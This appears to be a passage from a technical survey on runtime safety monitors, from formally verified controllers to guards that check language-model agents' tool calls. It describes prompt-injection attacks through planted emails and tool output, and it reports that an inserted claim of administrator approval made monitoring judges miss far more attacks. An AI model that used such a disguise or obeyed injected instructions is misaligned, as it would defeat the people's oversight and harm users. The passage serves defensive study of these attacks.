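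Even a much better judge can be wrong in most of the cases where it blocks an action. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the judge has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The judge blocks 90 harmful actions and misses ten. It also blocks 1% of the 99,900 safe actions, which is 999. Only about 8% of its 1,089 blocks are correct.

In general, if a share *h* of actions is harmful, the miss rate is *m* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of blocks that are right is

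*h*(1 − *m*) / (*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*).

When *h* is small, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the miss rate:

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful actions caught | Safe actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this calculation for software that looks for intruders on a computer network. He assumed a million log records a day, of which 20 came from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of one in 1,000, only 2% would be right. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms well before the share of correct ones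 fell that low.

How much these false alarms matter depends on how much time and attention each block takes. In the example, the gate blocks about 11 safe actions for each harmful one it catches. If each block delays the agent by a minute, stopping a fraudulent transfer is worth the delays. If a person has to review every block, they will find nothing wrong in 92% of cases and may begin to approve the blocked actions by habit.

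The miss rate matters more when an agent can keep trying. If each harmful attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

### Ray's test of 23 judges

Ray compared 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether agents obey malicious text hidden in emails, web pages and other data. The instructions included 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals. The judges, mostly general language models, rated how likely each instruction was to violate a policy.

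Ray measured how often a judge gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen request, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1. The results ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models were not consistently better. No judge was clearly better than the reference, Gemma-2-9B, which scored 0.81. But with only 35 attacks, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

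The test may also underestimate the judges, because they saw each instruction without its context. A request to pay an invoice is harmless if it comes from the user but an attack if it comes from a planted email. In a second test, Ray gave three models 123 pairs of cases with the same action and text, differing only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. The model with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorised case higher in 116 pairs. The model with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs and scored the two cases equally in the other 108, while the model with half a billion scored them equally in every pair.

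Judges that read text can also be manipulated. Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action and kept the threshold fixed. Misses rose clearly for eight of the 11 judges in this test, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. The same claim would not affect the spending cap, which depends only on the amount, the recipient and the date.

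### A statistical guarantee and its limits

Ray's way of setting the threshold comes with a guarantee about misses. It uses conformal calibration, a statistical method that works with any judge, good or bad:

1. Collect *n* examples of harmful actions and have the judge score them.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, δ.
3. Multiply *n* + 1 by δ and round down to get a whole number *k*.
4. Use the *k*th lowest score as the threshold. If *k* is zero, block everything.

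A new harmful action is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the old ones. The chance that it scores below the *k*th lowest is therefore at most *k*/(*n* + 1), which is no more than δ.

This reasoning assumes that the harmful actions that occur in deployment are exchangeable with the examples, as if someone had shuffled them all together and drawn the examples at random. The assumption fails if attackers change their wording, if the agent gets new tools or if it responds to a block by rephrasing its request. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of examples, so a gate calibrated on an unlucky set can miss more than a fraction δ of harmful actions.

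The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a gate that blocks everything satisfies it. A gate blocks everything when δ is smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), so a target of 5% needs at least 19 harmful examples. Ray calibrated on half of the 35 attacks at a time, too few for that target, so all 23 gates blocked everything. With a target of 10%, the gate that used Gemma missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of ordinary requests. With a target of 20%, it missed 14% of the attacks, but the uncertainty range extended to 26%, so the test could not confirm that the gate met the target.

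Longer tasks need more examples. To keep the chance of any harmful action in a 20-step task below 5%, Ray's basic method divides the 5% equally among the steps. This allows a miss rate of 0.25% per step, which takes at least 399 examples. With exactly 399, the threshold is the lowest score among them, so if the judge gives even one harmful example a very low score, the gate would block almost everything. Developers can avoid dividing the 5% by calibrating on whole tasks, but then the tasks must be exchangeable.

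If an attacker can disguise harmful actions, Ray's bound on the risk for a task of *H* steps rises from δ to δ + *H*η, where η is the most the attacker can raise the miss rate. The smallest of the eight clear increases in the test was 20 percentage points, which would push the bound above 100% after five steps. Designers can compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, but only if they can prove an upper limit on η, which they can't do by testing a few disguises.

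### Blocking changes what the agent does next

All these rates apply to a fixed set of actions. When the gate blocks an action, a real agent notices and tries something else. Logs from an unguarded agent contain no blocks, so they cannot show what the agent would try after one.

Ray proves this with two imaginary agents that each take two steps. The first step is harmful with probability 0.1, say, and the judge cannot detect when. If the first step is allowed, the second is always harmless, so the two agents produce identical logs without a gate, and no analysis of those logs can show which agent a developer has. If the first step is blocked, agent A's second step is still harmless, but agent B's is harmful half the time. A gate that must prevent all harm has to block the first step of both agents. It can then allow A's second step but must block B's. On average, it blocks 0.9 harmless actions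 per task with A and 1.4 with B.

Ahad and colleagues studied what real agents do after a guard blocks an action. They ran 14 tasks a total of 420 times, with and without a guard. The agents saw either no outside text, text that agreed with the user, or text that contradicted the user. When the text contradicted the user, the guard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had asked. The guard also wrongly blocked nine authorised actions, and the user's request failed in all nine runs. These numbers are small and come from one guard.

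In Sankar and colleagues' experiments, agents recovered 48 blocked actions when they were told which rule they had broken and given a hint, compared with 34 when they were told only that the gate had refused. In *AgentGuard* (2026), the agent left harmless work unfinished because of an intervention in 55 of 300 guarded runs of coding tasks.

To measure the overall effect, Ray ran an agent on AgentDojo's tasks while hidden text tried to hijack it. The agent was a model with 7 billion parameters, and two other gates used smaller or equal models as judges:

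| | No gate | Strict gate (3-billion-parameter judge) | Lenient gate (7-billion-parameter judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in 949 runs | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Share of actions blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Share of user tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The strict gate clearly reduced attacks, but it did so by blocking most of the actions the agent tried. On the 560 office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient gate had little effect on task completion, but its overall effect on attacks could be due to chance.

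Ray then repeated the 389 runs from the three groups of tasks in which attacks had succeeded, and compared the paired outcomes with and without a gate. For the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and five only with it. For the lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking had led the agent into them.

Some of these reversals may be due to chance. The same 389 runs, repeated without a gate, produced 45 successful attacks the first time and 38 the second, so at least seven outcomes changed even though neither set had a gate. Pairing two sets of ungated runs in the same way would show how many reversals to expect from chance alone.

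## Why runtime enforcement supplements formal verification

Monitors miss hazards, block safe actions and can provoke new errors. A proof that the core system is safe, completed before anyone switches the system on, would avoid these problems. Engineers add monitors anyway, and the argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A proof covers a model of the system, not the system itself.
2. In an open environment, the model leaves out things that matter.
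3. Many core systems are too large, or depend too much on machine learning, for anyone to model or search them completely.
4. Checking one action in the present situation is easier than proving in advance that all future actions will be safe.

If all four are true, a small verified monitor adds assurance that a proof of the core system cannot give.

### A proof covers a model

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a safety proof shows a real machine is safe only as far as the model describes the machine adequately. A proof that the warehouse robot never hits a shelf would assume a minimum braking strength. If the brakes wear below that minimum, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer applies to the robot.

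However, the model does not have to be exact. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses the example of a water tank that must not overflow. Its model allows the controller to choose any flow up to a limit, so a single proof also covers a cautious controller that never exceeds half that limit. The paper then adds bounds for sensor error, a slow clock and disturbances in the flow. The proof of this larger model covers every combination within the bounds, but somebody has to choose the bounds, and the proof does not show that the real tank stays within them.

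### What an open environment leaves out of the model

*The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) describes autonomous systems as working in complex, changing or partly observable settings, towards goals that people can only partly define. A person asked to drive from York to London fills in the missing details on the way, but an autonomous car has to make those decisions itself.

Software agents raise the same difficulty. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026), a review of 262 papers, points out that an agent's behaviour depends on outside services, changing data and people's responses, which a fixed test setup cannot reproduce. Goals such as "use tools safely" also depend too much on context to be written as simple requirements on inputs and outputs.

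An accident in San Francisco shows how much reality can differ from a model. An ordinary car hit a pedestrian, who landed under a self-driving Cruise taxi, and the taxi dragged them several yards. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) doubt that any set of tests would have included a pedestrian arriving in this way. A formal proof would have covered the case only if its model included such a pedestrian.

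Designers can sometimes make the environment less open. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track, so that it no longer needs sophisticated perception. A proof can then cover most of what is likely to happen, which weakens the case for a separate monitor. Designers can't isolate a delivery robot in this way if it has to use public pavements.

### Which parts of a system engineers can verify

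The behaviour of a neural network depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to understand most such networks well enough for a proof. Researchers can guarantee that small changes to an image won't alter a network's answer, but only for fairly simple systems, not for a self-driving car's object detector.

Testing cannot replace the missing proof because it would take too long to demonstrate a very low failure rate. ELEKTRA's years in service were too few to establish one. Airliners are allowed at most about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and engineers would need roughly a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years, to support that figure by testing alone.

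Formal verification has succeeded for parts of autonomous systems. In 2012 Holger Täubig and colleagues published a formally verified collision-avoidance program for vehicles and mobile robots. The program calculates the area a vehicle would cover while braking, and stops the vehicle if a laser scanner detects an obstacle there. This example fits the argument for monitors, because the program is small, has a precise requirement and itself acts as a monitor.

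Checking the core system's software is worthwhile even when the check is incomplete. In *Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics*, Desai, Dreossi and Seshia (2017) applied a model checker to about 3,500 lines of code that control a surveillance drone. Within a few minutes, it found that the drone could take off with a low battery. Simulations had missed this bug because the simulated drone always started fully charged. The researchers also call their method "systematic testing" because it may not reach every state of the software.

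### Proving what an agent will try to do

Some autonomous systems make their high-level decisions in a separate program that works with explicit beliefs and goals. Verifiers can then prove properties of these decisions without modelling the whole machine. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) argues that the most important thing to establish is that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. One such property is

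□ B ¬*bad*

where □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes". In words, the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening.

The computer scientist Louise Dennis gives a small example. An agent has two rules: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow the path if it believes there is a path. The model checker checks all four combinations of these beliefs. When the agent believes there is both an obstacle and a path, both rules apply, and a program without a clear priority may follow the path. According to Dennis, this is typical of the errors the approach detects. Once the developers give stopping priority, they can prove that the agent will try to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle.

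A verified agent can still cause harm, because the proof covers only what the agent believes and attempts. The security robot that drove into a fallen toddler had not detected him. An agent in its place could have satisfied the property, since it would never have believed there was an obstacle. The agent may also try to stop and fail because the brakes are worn. The proof for the agent in Safe-ROS has the same form and the same two gaps. A monitor with its own distance sensor and brake can narrow both gaps but not close them.

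### What makes a single action easy to check

A monitor needs only the present state and the proposed command to check an action, but deciding what to check is difficult. If the water tank's monitor checks only that the water is below the rim, it reacts after the tank has overflowed, as Mitsch and Platzer note. The monitor needs a condition that ensures the controller can still keep the tank safe after the action, and finding one requires a proof about how the tank will behave.

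Engineers can do that proof in advance. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on safety rules for self-driving cars, describes how ModelPlex does the theorem proving offline and leaves only arithmetic for run time. For one of Mitsch and Platzer's models, a ground robot that avoids obstacles, the safety proof took 3,350 steps, but the resulting check on the controller's commands contains only 108 arithmetic, comparison and logical operations.

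Checking a single action is therefore easy largely because someone has already completed a harder proof. The position paper *Model Check What You Can, Runtime Verify the Rest* (2014) argues for a single technology that combines model checking and runtime verification, so that developers can choose how much to verify beforehand and how much during operation.

Engineers can also be much more confident in a check this small. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that, for a component nobody has analysed, 10,000 hours without a failure support a prediction of only about 10,000 more. If analysis has already made engineers 95% confident that the component has no faults, the same test makes another 100,000 failure-free hours likely. Engineers can realistically reach that confidence for a check of 108 operations, but not for a large neural network. They can then use Littlewood and Rushby's result on possibly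 perfect channels to convert this confidence into a bound on the failures of the whole system.

### ModelPlex and a worked check

ModelPlex derives three kinds of monitor from a verified model. Suppose a tank holds 10 litres and now contains 7. The controller sets the flow every 2 seconds, with positive values for filling and negative ones for draining. The model allows any flow *f* that satisfies

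−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε

where *m* is the capacity, *x* the present amount and ε the longest time until the next decision. The upper limit is (10 − 7)/2, or 1.5 litres per second.

- **The controller monitor** checks each command before it takes effect. A flow of 2 litres per second would bring the tank to 11 litres, so the monitor rejects it and substitutes a safe action, such as draining. A flow of 1.2 passes.
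- **The model monitor** compares the next reading with the model's prediction, 7 + 1.2 × 2 = 9.4 litres. If the sensor shows 9.5, an extra 0.05 litres per second is coming from somewhere. The tank has not overflowed and the controller has obeyed its limit, but the proof no longer covers what is happening, so the monitor switches to the safe action.
- **The prediction monitor** allows for a bounded deviation before it happens. If up to 0.05 litres per second of extra water might enter, a commanded flow of 1.5 could bring the tank to 10.1 litres. The monitor therefore accepts at most 1.45.

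Mitsch and Platzer simulated a similar case with the first two monitors. After 4 seconds, the controller monitor immediately caught an unsafe command. An unexplained inflow began at 12 seconds, and the model monitor detected it at the next reading, 2 seconds later. The inflow was small enough that draining still prevented an overflow. The controller monitor alone would have missed the inflow because nothing was wrong with the commands.

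A real sensor would not read exactly 9.4 every time, so the monitor needs bounds on the error. Suppose the sensor may be wrong by 0.2 litres, the real inflow may exceed the commanded inflow by 5%, and the clock is accurate. The flow limit becomes (10 − 7 − 0.2)/(1.05 × 2), or about 1.33 litres per second. The tank fills more slowly, but the monitor can ignore errors within these bounds because the proof already allows for them.

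The controller monitor checks only the values before and after a decision, so the controller can be a black box. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies this method to cars driven by neural networks. In a simple example with position *p*, chosen velocity *v*⁺ and reaction interval *T*, the main check is *p* + *Tv*⁺ > 0. If the car is at 10 metres and *T* is half a second, a velocity of −15 metres per second passes because the car would still be at 2.5 metres, while −25 fails because the car would be at −2.5 metres.

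Stopping is one of several possible responses when the model monitor detects a deviation. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses such monitors to detect when a learning system has left its model, then goes beyond a single fixed model by changing the equations, the control program and the safety proof together.

Mitsch and Platzer did not verify the translation of the monitor's formula into the program that runs on the machine. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes later work that extends the chain of proof to executable controllers and includes a verified program for checking the proofs.

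### A drone and its safe tube

Desai and colleagues monitor an assumption that their model checking relies on, rather than deriving the monitor from a proof. Their planner divides each drone trip into straight segments. They assume that the drone stays within a tube around each segment, and the planner chooses routes whose tubes touch no obstacle. While the assumption holds, the drone cannot hit anything on the map.

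If the tube is too narrow, the drone will keep leaving it, and if it is too wide, the planner will reject usable routes. The researchers therefore fitted a formula for the radius to more than 1,000 trajectories. For a level flight of 10 metres along one axis of the map, the formula gives a radius of about 1.7 metres. If the drone drifts 1.5 metres from the line, it is still inside the tube, but the remaining margin is below the 0.2 that the researchers treat as comfortable. At 1.8 metres the drone is outside the tube, so the assumption is false and the earlier model checking no longer rules out a collision.

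Two of 50 flights around a figure of eight left the predicted tube. The assumption therefore needs to be checked during flight, even though the researchers had fitted the formula to so much data. They suggest treating a shrinking margin as an early warning but do not test whether acting on it prevents collisions, and they report only simulation results. Their planner also assumes that obstacles stay still, and the tube monitor would not detect a crane swinging into the drone's path.

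### The monitor has a model too

A critic can object that a runtime monitor, like a formal proof, depends on assumptions that may be wrong. The monitor's rules assume a certain braking distance, and it relies on sensors to detect its surroundings. If the assumed distance or the sensor data is wrong, verifying the monitor's code does not help.

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as "other", and changed its classification several more times, including to a bicycle, so it never determined where she was heading. A verified monitor that relied on this software's predictions would have based its checks on incorrect information.

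A monitor can often use a simpler model than the core system. The monitor in Perception Simplex, for example, detects obstacles without identifying them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting a generous safety box around each unidentified object, but add that even this simpler perception is hard to assure if it uses machine learning.

ModelPlex partly addresses this problem in another way, because its model monitor checks whether the model still fits. But the monitor can check only measured values, and a faulty sensor may report values that fit the model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that can observe only part of their own state.

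### Hazards that nobody foresaw

An incomplete hazard list weakens both the proof and the monitor. Masson mentions a second accident with the same model of security robot, in Washington in 2017, when one fell down a flight of stairs into a fountain. A monitor that only measured the distance to obstacles would not have reacted, because the danger was a drop.

Unlike a list of known dangers, a monitor that checks for deviations from a model can react to a problem whose cause nobody foresaw. The water tank's monitor reacts to extra water whether it comes from a stuck valve, a burst pipe or rain. But the monitor can only detect deviations that affect something in the model, so it would do nothing if the water became scalding hot while its level stayed normal.

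Some harms also involve no accident that a monitor would detect. A self-driving taxi can block a fire engine by standing still in front of it, without breaking any rule against collisions. San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which self-driving taxis got in the way of emergency services.

### A monitor as an excuse for poor design

Developers who trust the monitor may put less effort into the core system, which can cancel out the benefit. If the monitor misses one dangerous situation in 1,000 and the core system causes one such situation a year, harm occurs about once every 1,000 years. If a careless design causes one a day, harm occurs about once every 2.7 years with the same monitor.

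Developers have reason to count a monitor's interventions because they can reveal faults in the system. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent alarms from the model monitor as a sign that the model needs revision. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend checking less critical conditions as early indicators. If a car should stay at least a metre from pedestrians, repeated violations by one car may mean that its sensors are dirty, while violations across the fleet suggest a fault in the design. Developers can then correct the fault before it leads to a collision. This works only if they investigate each intervention as a defect rather than take it as proof that the safety system works.

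### Detection that comes too late

A monitor may also detect a mismatch between the model and reality too late for recovery. In the simulated tank, the inflow continued for 2 seconds before the model monitor could detect it. A large enough leak would have overfilled the tank in that time.

The prediction monitor solves this problem only for deviations within a known bound. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model, no method can guarantee safety. Without a bound, the monitor can still start the safe action as soon as a reading reveals the deviation, which may reduce the harm. A sudden, complete loss of the warehouse robot's brakes falls outside any useful bound, so the designers need a second brake as well as a monitor.

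### Bloomfield and Rushby's layers

Bloomfield and Rushby respond to these weaknesses by using several layers of checks. They concluded in 2025 that developers cannot yet show that components based on machine learning are free of faults, so the surrounding system has to limit the damage. Their pattern comes from nuclear power:

| Layer | Nuclear plant | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | A control system runs the plant efficiently | A learned system drives |
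| Early correction | A limitation system keeps the plant within safe limits while it continues to run | A separately developed learned system avoids risky situations |
| Last resort | A highly assured system shuts the plant down | A conventional, highly assured system brakes |

Suppose the driving system recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system detects only an unidentified obstacle and would brake hard. The middle layer does not recognise the box either, but it can act earlier and change lanes. The passengers avoid an abrupt stop, and the emergency system does not have to intervene.

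Some situations are hard for both learned systems, so Bloomfield and Rushby do not multiply their failure rates. The claim that the car is safe depends on the emergency system. The middle layer has to make emergency braking rare enough for people to accept, and showing this requires much weaker evidence than showing that the car is safe.

The last layer still has to cover every serious hazard, but braking does not cover them all. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that needed 37 categories to classify 5.9 million accidents with human drivers. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing about sideways collisions at intersections. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest several emergency systems for different conditions, such as radar and braking in dense traffic, and cameras and speed control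 on a highway. An assured detector would choose between them, which adds another component that can be wrong. They do not report a trial of this design.

The same thinking applies to "guardrails", a common name for checks that limit what an AI model takes in or produces. In *New white paper* (2024), which announces a paper on the subject, the University of York asks whether the concept is too simplistic and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. If a guardrail is one of several layers of protection, its designers have to state which hazard it covers, how often it may fail and which layer acts when it does.

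### Cheaper proofs and the remaining gap

The third premise is partly about how much work proof takes, and that amount is falling. One of Mitsch and Platzer's monitors is for a car that adapts to speed limits. Deriving it with an older tool took 377 steps, 247 of which a person had to carry out. Their newer tool derived a monitor for the same system automatically in about 2 seconds.

By late 2026, AI systems can write machine-checked proofs of mathematical results that had been open for decades. Because a computer checks every step, engineers can use such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. This should make monitors easier to verify and make it practical to verify larger parts of the core system, such as planning software that was too much work to verify by hand.

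A formal proof needs an exact statement to prove. Nobody can yet define formally what makes a pattern of pixels a pedestrian, so it is unclear what a proof of correct pedestrian detection would have to show. An AI that writes proofs also has to start from a model that somebody supplies or that it builds from data. It can prove that a robot with brakes of a given strength will stop in time, but engineers still have to measure the brakes, and a monitor has to detect during operation when they have worn below that strength.

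## Guardian agents for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses a step, carries it out with a software tool and reads the result. A tool might send an email, run code or move a robot's arm. Nobody can model such an agent accurately enough to prove much about its choices, but a monitor can check each tool call before it runs. Tool calls are the agent's only way to affect the world, apart from the text it shows its user. Developers usually call such a monitor a guard.

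### One tool call, from proposal to verdict

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and often receives money, but the agent might pick a different Bob, such as a new colleague. With a rule about recipients, a guard would handle the transfer like this:

1. The language model proposes a call to the transfer tool, with a recipient and an amount. No money has moved yet.
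2. The software that runs the agent passes the call to the guard instead of the bank.
3. The guard looks up its rules for transfers. One of them applies whenever the recipient is not a verified family member.
4. If the recipient is the son, the rule does not apply and the transfer goes ahead.
5. If the recipient is the colleague, the guard pauses the agent and asks the user. The transfer proceeds if the user approves it, and otherwise the guard ends the task.

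The rule covers only the recipient. If the user meant the colleague and the agent chose the son, the guard would allow the transfer.

A guard can also refuse a call, replace it with another action, or return it to the agent with an explanation. In *GuardianAgentBench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a guard that first explains the problem and gives the agent up to two chances to correct the call. If the problem remains, the guard blocks the call and sends a person the full history.

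In step 3, a second model can replace the written rules. *ToolSafe* (2026) presents TS-Guard, a model that reads the user's request, the history and the proposed call. It then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack by a third party, and whether the call is safe. If an instruction hidden in an invoice had caused the agent to propose the transfer, the second check could detect the attack, while the rule above would check only who receives the money.

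A gate can enforce the family rule exactly, because the rule is a safety property of the kind Ray's theorem covers. A model can judge cases that no written rule covers, but it will sometimes be wrong.

### AgentSpec, with rules written in advance

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as a tool call or a change in the agent's surroundings. The check is a list of conditions that must all hold for the enforcement to apply. The enforcement can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a different action, or make the language model reconsider. Wang and colleagues added AgentSpec to LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, without changing the agents' own logic.

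One rule for a household robot is triggered by "pour" and stops the robot if the target is not on a list of things that may get wet. A robot told to pour water onto a laptop can still fill the mug and find the laptop, but the guard stops it before it pours. This one rule covered 96 of the 250 hazardous tasks in the test.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three areas, each time comparing an agent with the guard to the same agent without it. In the household test, the unguarded agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, and the guarded agent carried out none. With the guard, the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

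In the coding test, the researchers gave an agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run a program in response to 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The share rises to 91% if two categories are excluded because the agent's programs did not contain the fault being tested, which is consistent with the researchers' own figure of over 90%. Most of the remaining misses were programs that could leak information indirectly, for example through their running time. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 17% of them harmless. The test included no ordinary programming tasks, so it does not measure how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

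In the third area, driving, the guarded system obeyed the law in all eight scenarios. These high scores show that AgentSpec can express the necessary rules and apply them. They are weaker evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar hazards, because the researchers wrote the rules from the risk descriptions in the test sets.

Wang and colleagues also had o1, an OpenAI model, write the rules. For the coding agent and the household robot, they gave o1 a tenth of the risky cases as examples. Its rules caught 87% of the remaining risky programs. For the robot, about 96% of the actions the rules stopped were unsafe, but the rules caught only 71% of the unsafe actions. One rule banned all pouring, including watering plants. Another failed to block putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. In the driving test, o1's rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

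Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents ran for 10 to 25 seconds on average. The delay is much longer when a rule requires a person's approval or a further check by a language model.

### ProbGuard, which acts before a predicted violation

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an agent will stay safe from now on, and the guard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold. Suppose a household agent is boiling water when the user asks it to fetch a package from the porch, and a rule forbids it to be out of the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. The danger grows throughout those 10 minutes, and *ProbGuard* can intervene during them, while a guard that waits for a violation does nothing until they are over.

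The developer first chooses yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The system then records the agent at work and counts how often one state follows another. In the researchers' example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those cases the stove was on in the next state, which gives a probability of about 17%.

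The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The system adds one to the count of every step that could physically happen, so that it doesn't treat a rare step as impossible. If a state has four possible next steps and one of them never occurred in 20 visits, that step's estimated probability is 1/24 instead of zero.

A small invented example shows how the prediction works. An agent in the kitchen with the stove on finishes cooking and turns the stove off with probability 0.7, and otherwise leaves the room. Once outside, it comes back with probability 0.6, switches the stove off remotely with probability 0.1, and stays away too long with probability 0.3. Let *a* be the probability of staying safe from inside the kitchen and *b* the probability from outside. Then

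*a* = 0.7 + 0.3*b* and *b* = 0.1 + 0.6*a*,

which gives about 0.89 for *a* and 0.63 for *b*. With a threshold of 0.7, the guard intervenes when the agent leaves the kitchen. With 0.9, it intervenes as soon as the stove is on, although 89% of such runs would end safely anyway.

The guard can stop the agent or add a warning to its instructions. The warning names the rule, the current state and the risky step, but the agent remains free to ignore it. The researchers tested both responses on household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model:

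| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, stopping the agent prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but at least 87% of runs ended with neither harm nor a completed task. Warnings led to about as many completed tasks as the most lenient stopping rule, with half as many unsafe runs. Sankar and colleagues likewise found that agents recover more often when they learn why a gate refused an action.

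ProbGuard's developers also report that it used 12% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) than AgentSpec, but they give no unsafe or completion rates for AgentSpec on these tasks.

The driving test used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written logic and contains no language model. The guard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. Each check takes about 100 milliseconds, so a warning of 0.01 seconds is useless. Raising the threshold to 0.7 extended the 0.01-second warning to 15 seconds, but the guard then raised false alarms on all the safe drives. At 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%.

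ProbGuard often warned earlier than REDriver, an older system for predicting traffic violations. But ProbGuard's developers don't report REDriver's false-alarm rate, and a predictor can warn earlier by warning more often.

For household agents, calculating the probability at each decision takes 430 milliseconds. The system therefore calculates it in advance for every state and looks it up during operation, which keeps the delay below 50 milliseconds with up to 32 states. Each extra yes-or-no condition can double the number of states, so this approach suits agents with a few well-understood hazards.

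The probabilities are rough because the researchers learned each model from only 30 runs. For household tasks, they would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that an estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. Even that guarantee assumes that the chosen conditions capture everything relevant. If the danger also depends on whether the pot contains water or oil, and no condition records this, more runs will not correct the estimate.

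### GuardAgent, which writes its own checks

AgentSpec's rules must be written as code before the agent starts, whereas GuardAgent (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lets developers write rules in ordinary language. For each request, a language model reads the rules and the watched agent's log, drafts a plan for checking them, and turns the plan into a short Python program. The program's result determines whether the agent's answer or action goes through.

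In one case, a nurse asked a hospital agent a question that required the medication and diagnosis databases, but the rules did not allow nurses to see diagnoses. GuardAgent's program compared the databases the agent needed with those open to nurses and refused the request. When a language model checked the same case without writing a program, it added the diagnosis database to the list of databases open to nurses on its own and allowed the request.

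Xiang and colleagues built two tests. The first has 316 requests for hospital records from physicians, nurses and administrators, and the guard should refuse about half of them. The second has 200 tasks on websites, half of which break one of six rules, such as a ban on renting a car without a driver's licence. These are the shares of correct decisions with GPT-4:

| Guard | Hospital records | Websites |
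|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 98.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 judging without a program | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Rules added to the agent's own instructions | 81.0% | 77.5% |
| Llama Guard, a separate model that detects harmful text | 50.3% | 51.0% |

GuardAgent's accuracy was above 98% on the first test and above 83% on the second with all four language models tested. Writing a program helped most on websites. Llama Guard did no better than guessing because its training covers harmful text, not who may see which records.

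Overall accuracy does not distinguish missed violations from wrongly blocked tasks. On the website test, GuardAgent with GPT-4 blocked no permitted tasks but missed 20 of the 100 violations. With Meta's Llama 3.3, it missed six but blocked eight permitted tasks. Xiang and colleagues report that GuardAgent never reduced the agents' task performance, which is inconsistent with those eight blocks. Violations would be much rarer in normal use than in the test, so with Llama 3.3's error rates, most blocks would be wrong, as in the base-rate example.

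The guard also depends on its rules being worded correctly. The rule printed in the paper allows a flight booking only if the user has not been vaccinated, the opposite of what the researchers intended. A program that followed this rule literally would refuse to book flights for vaccinated users.

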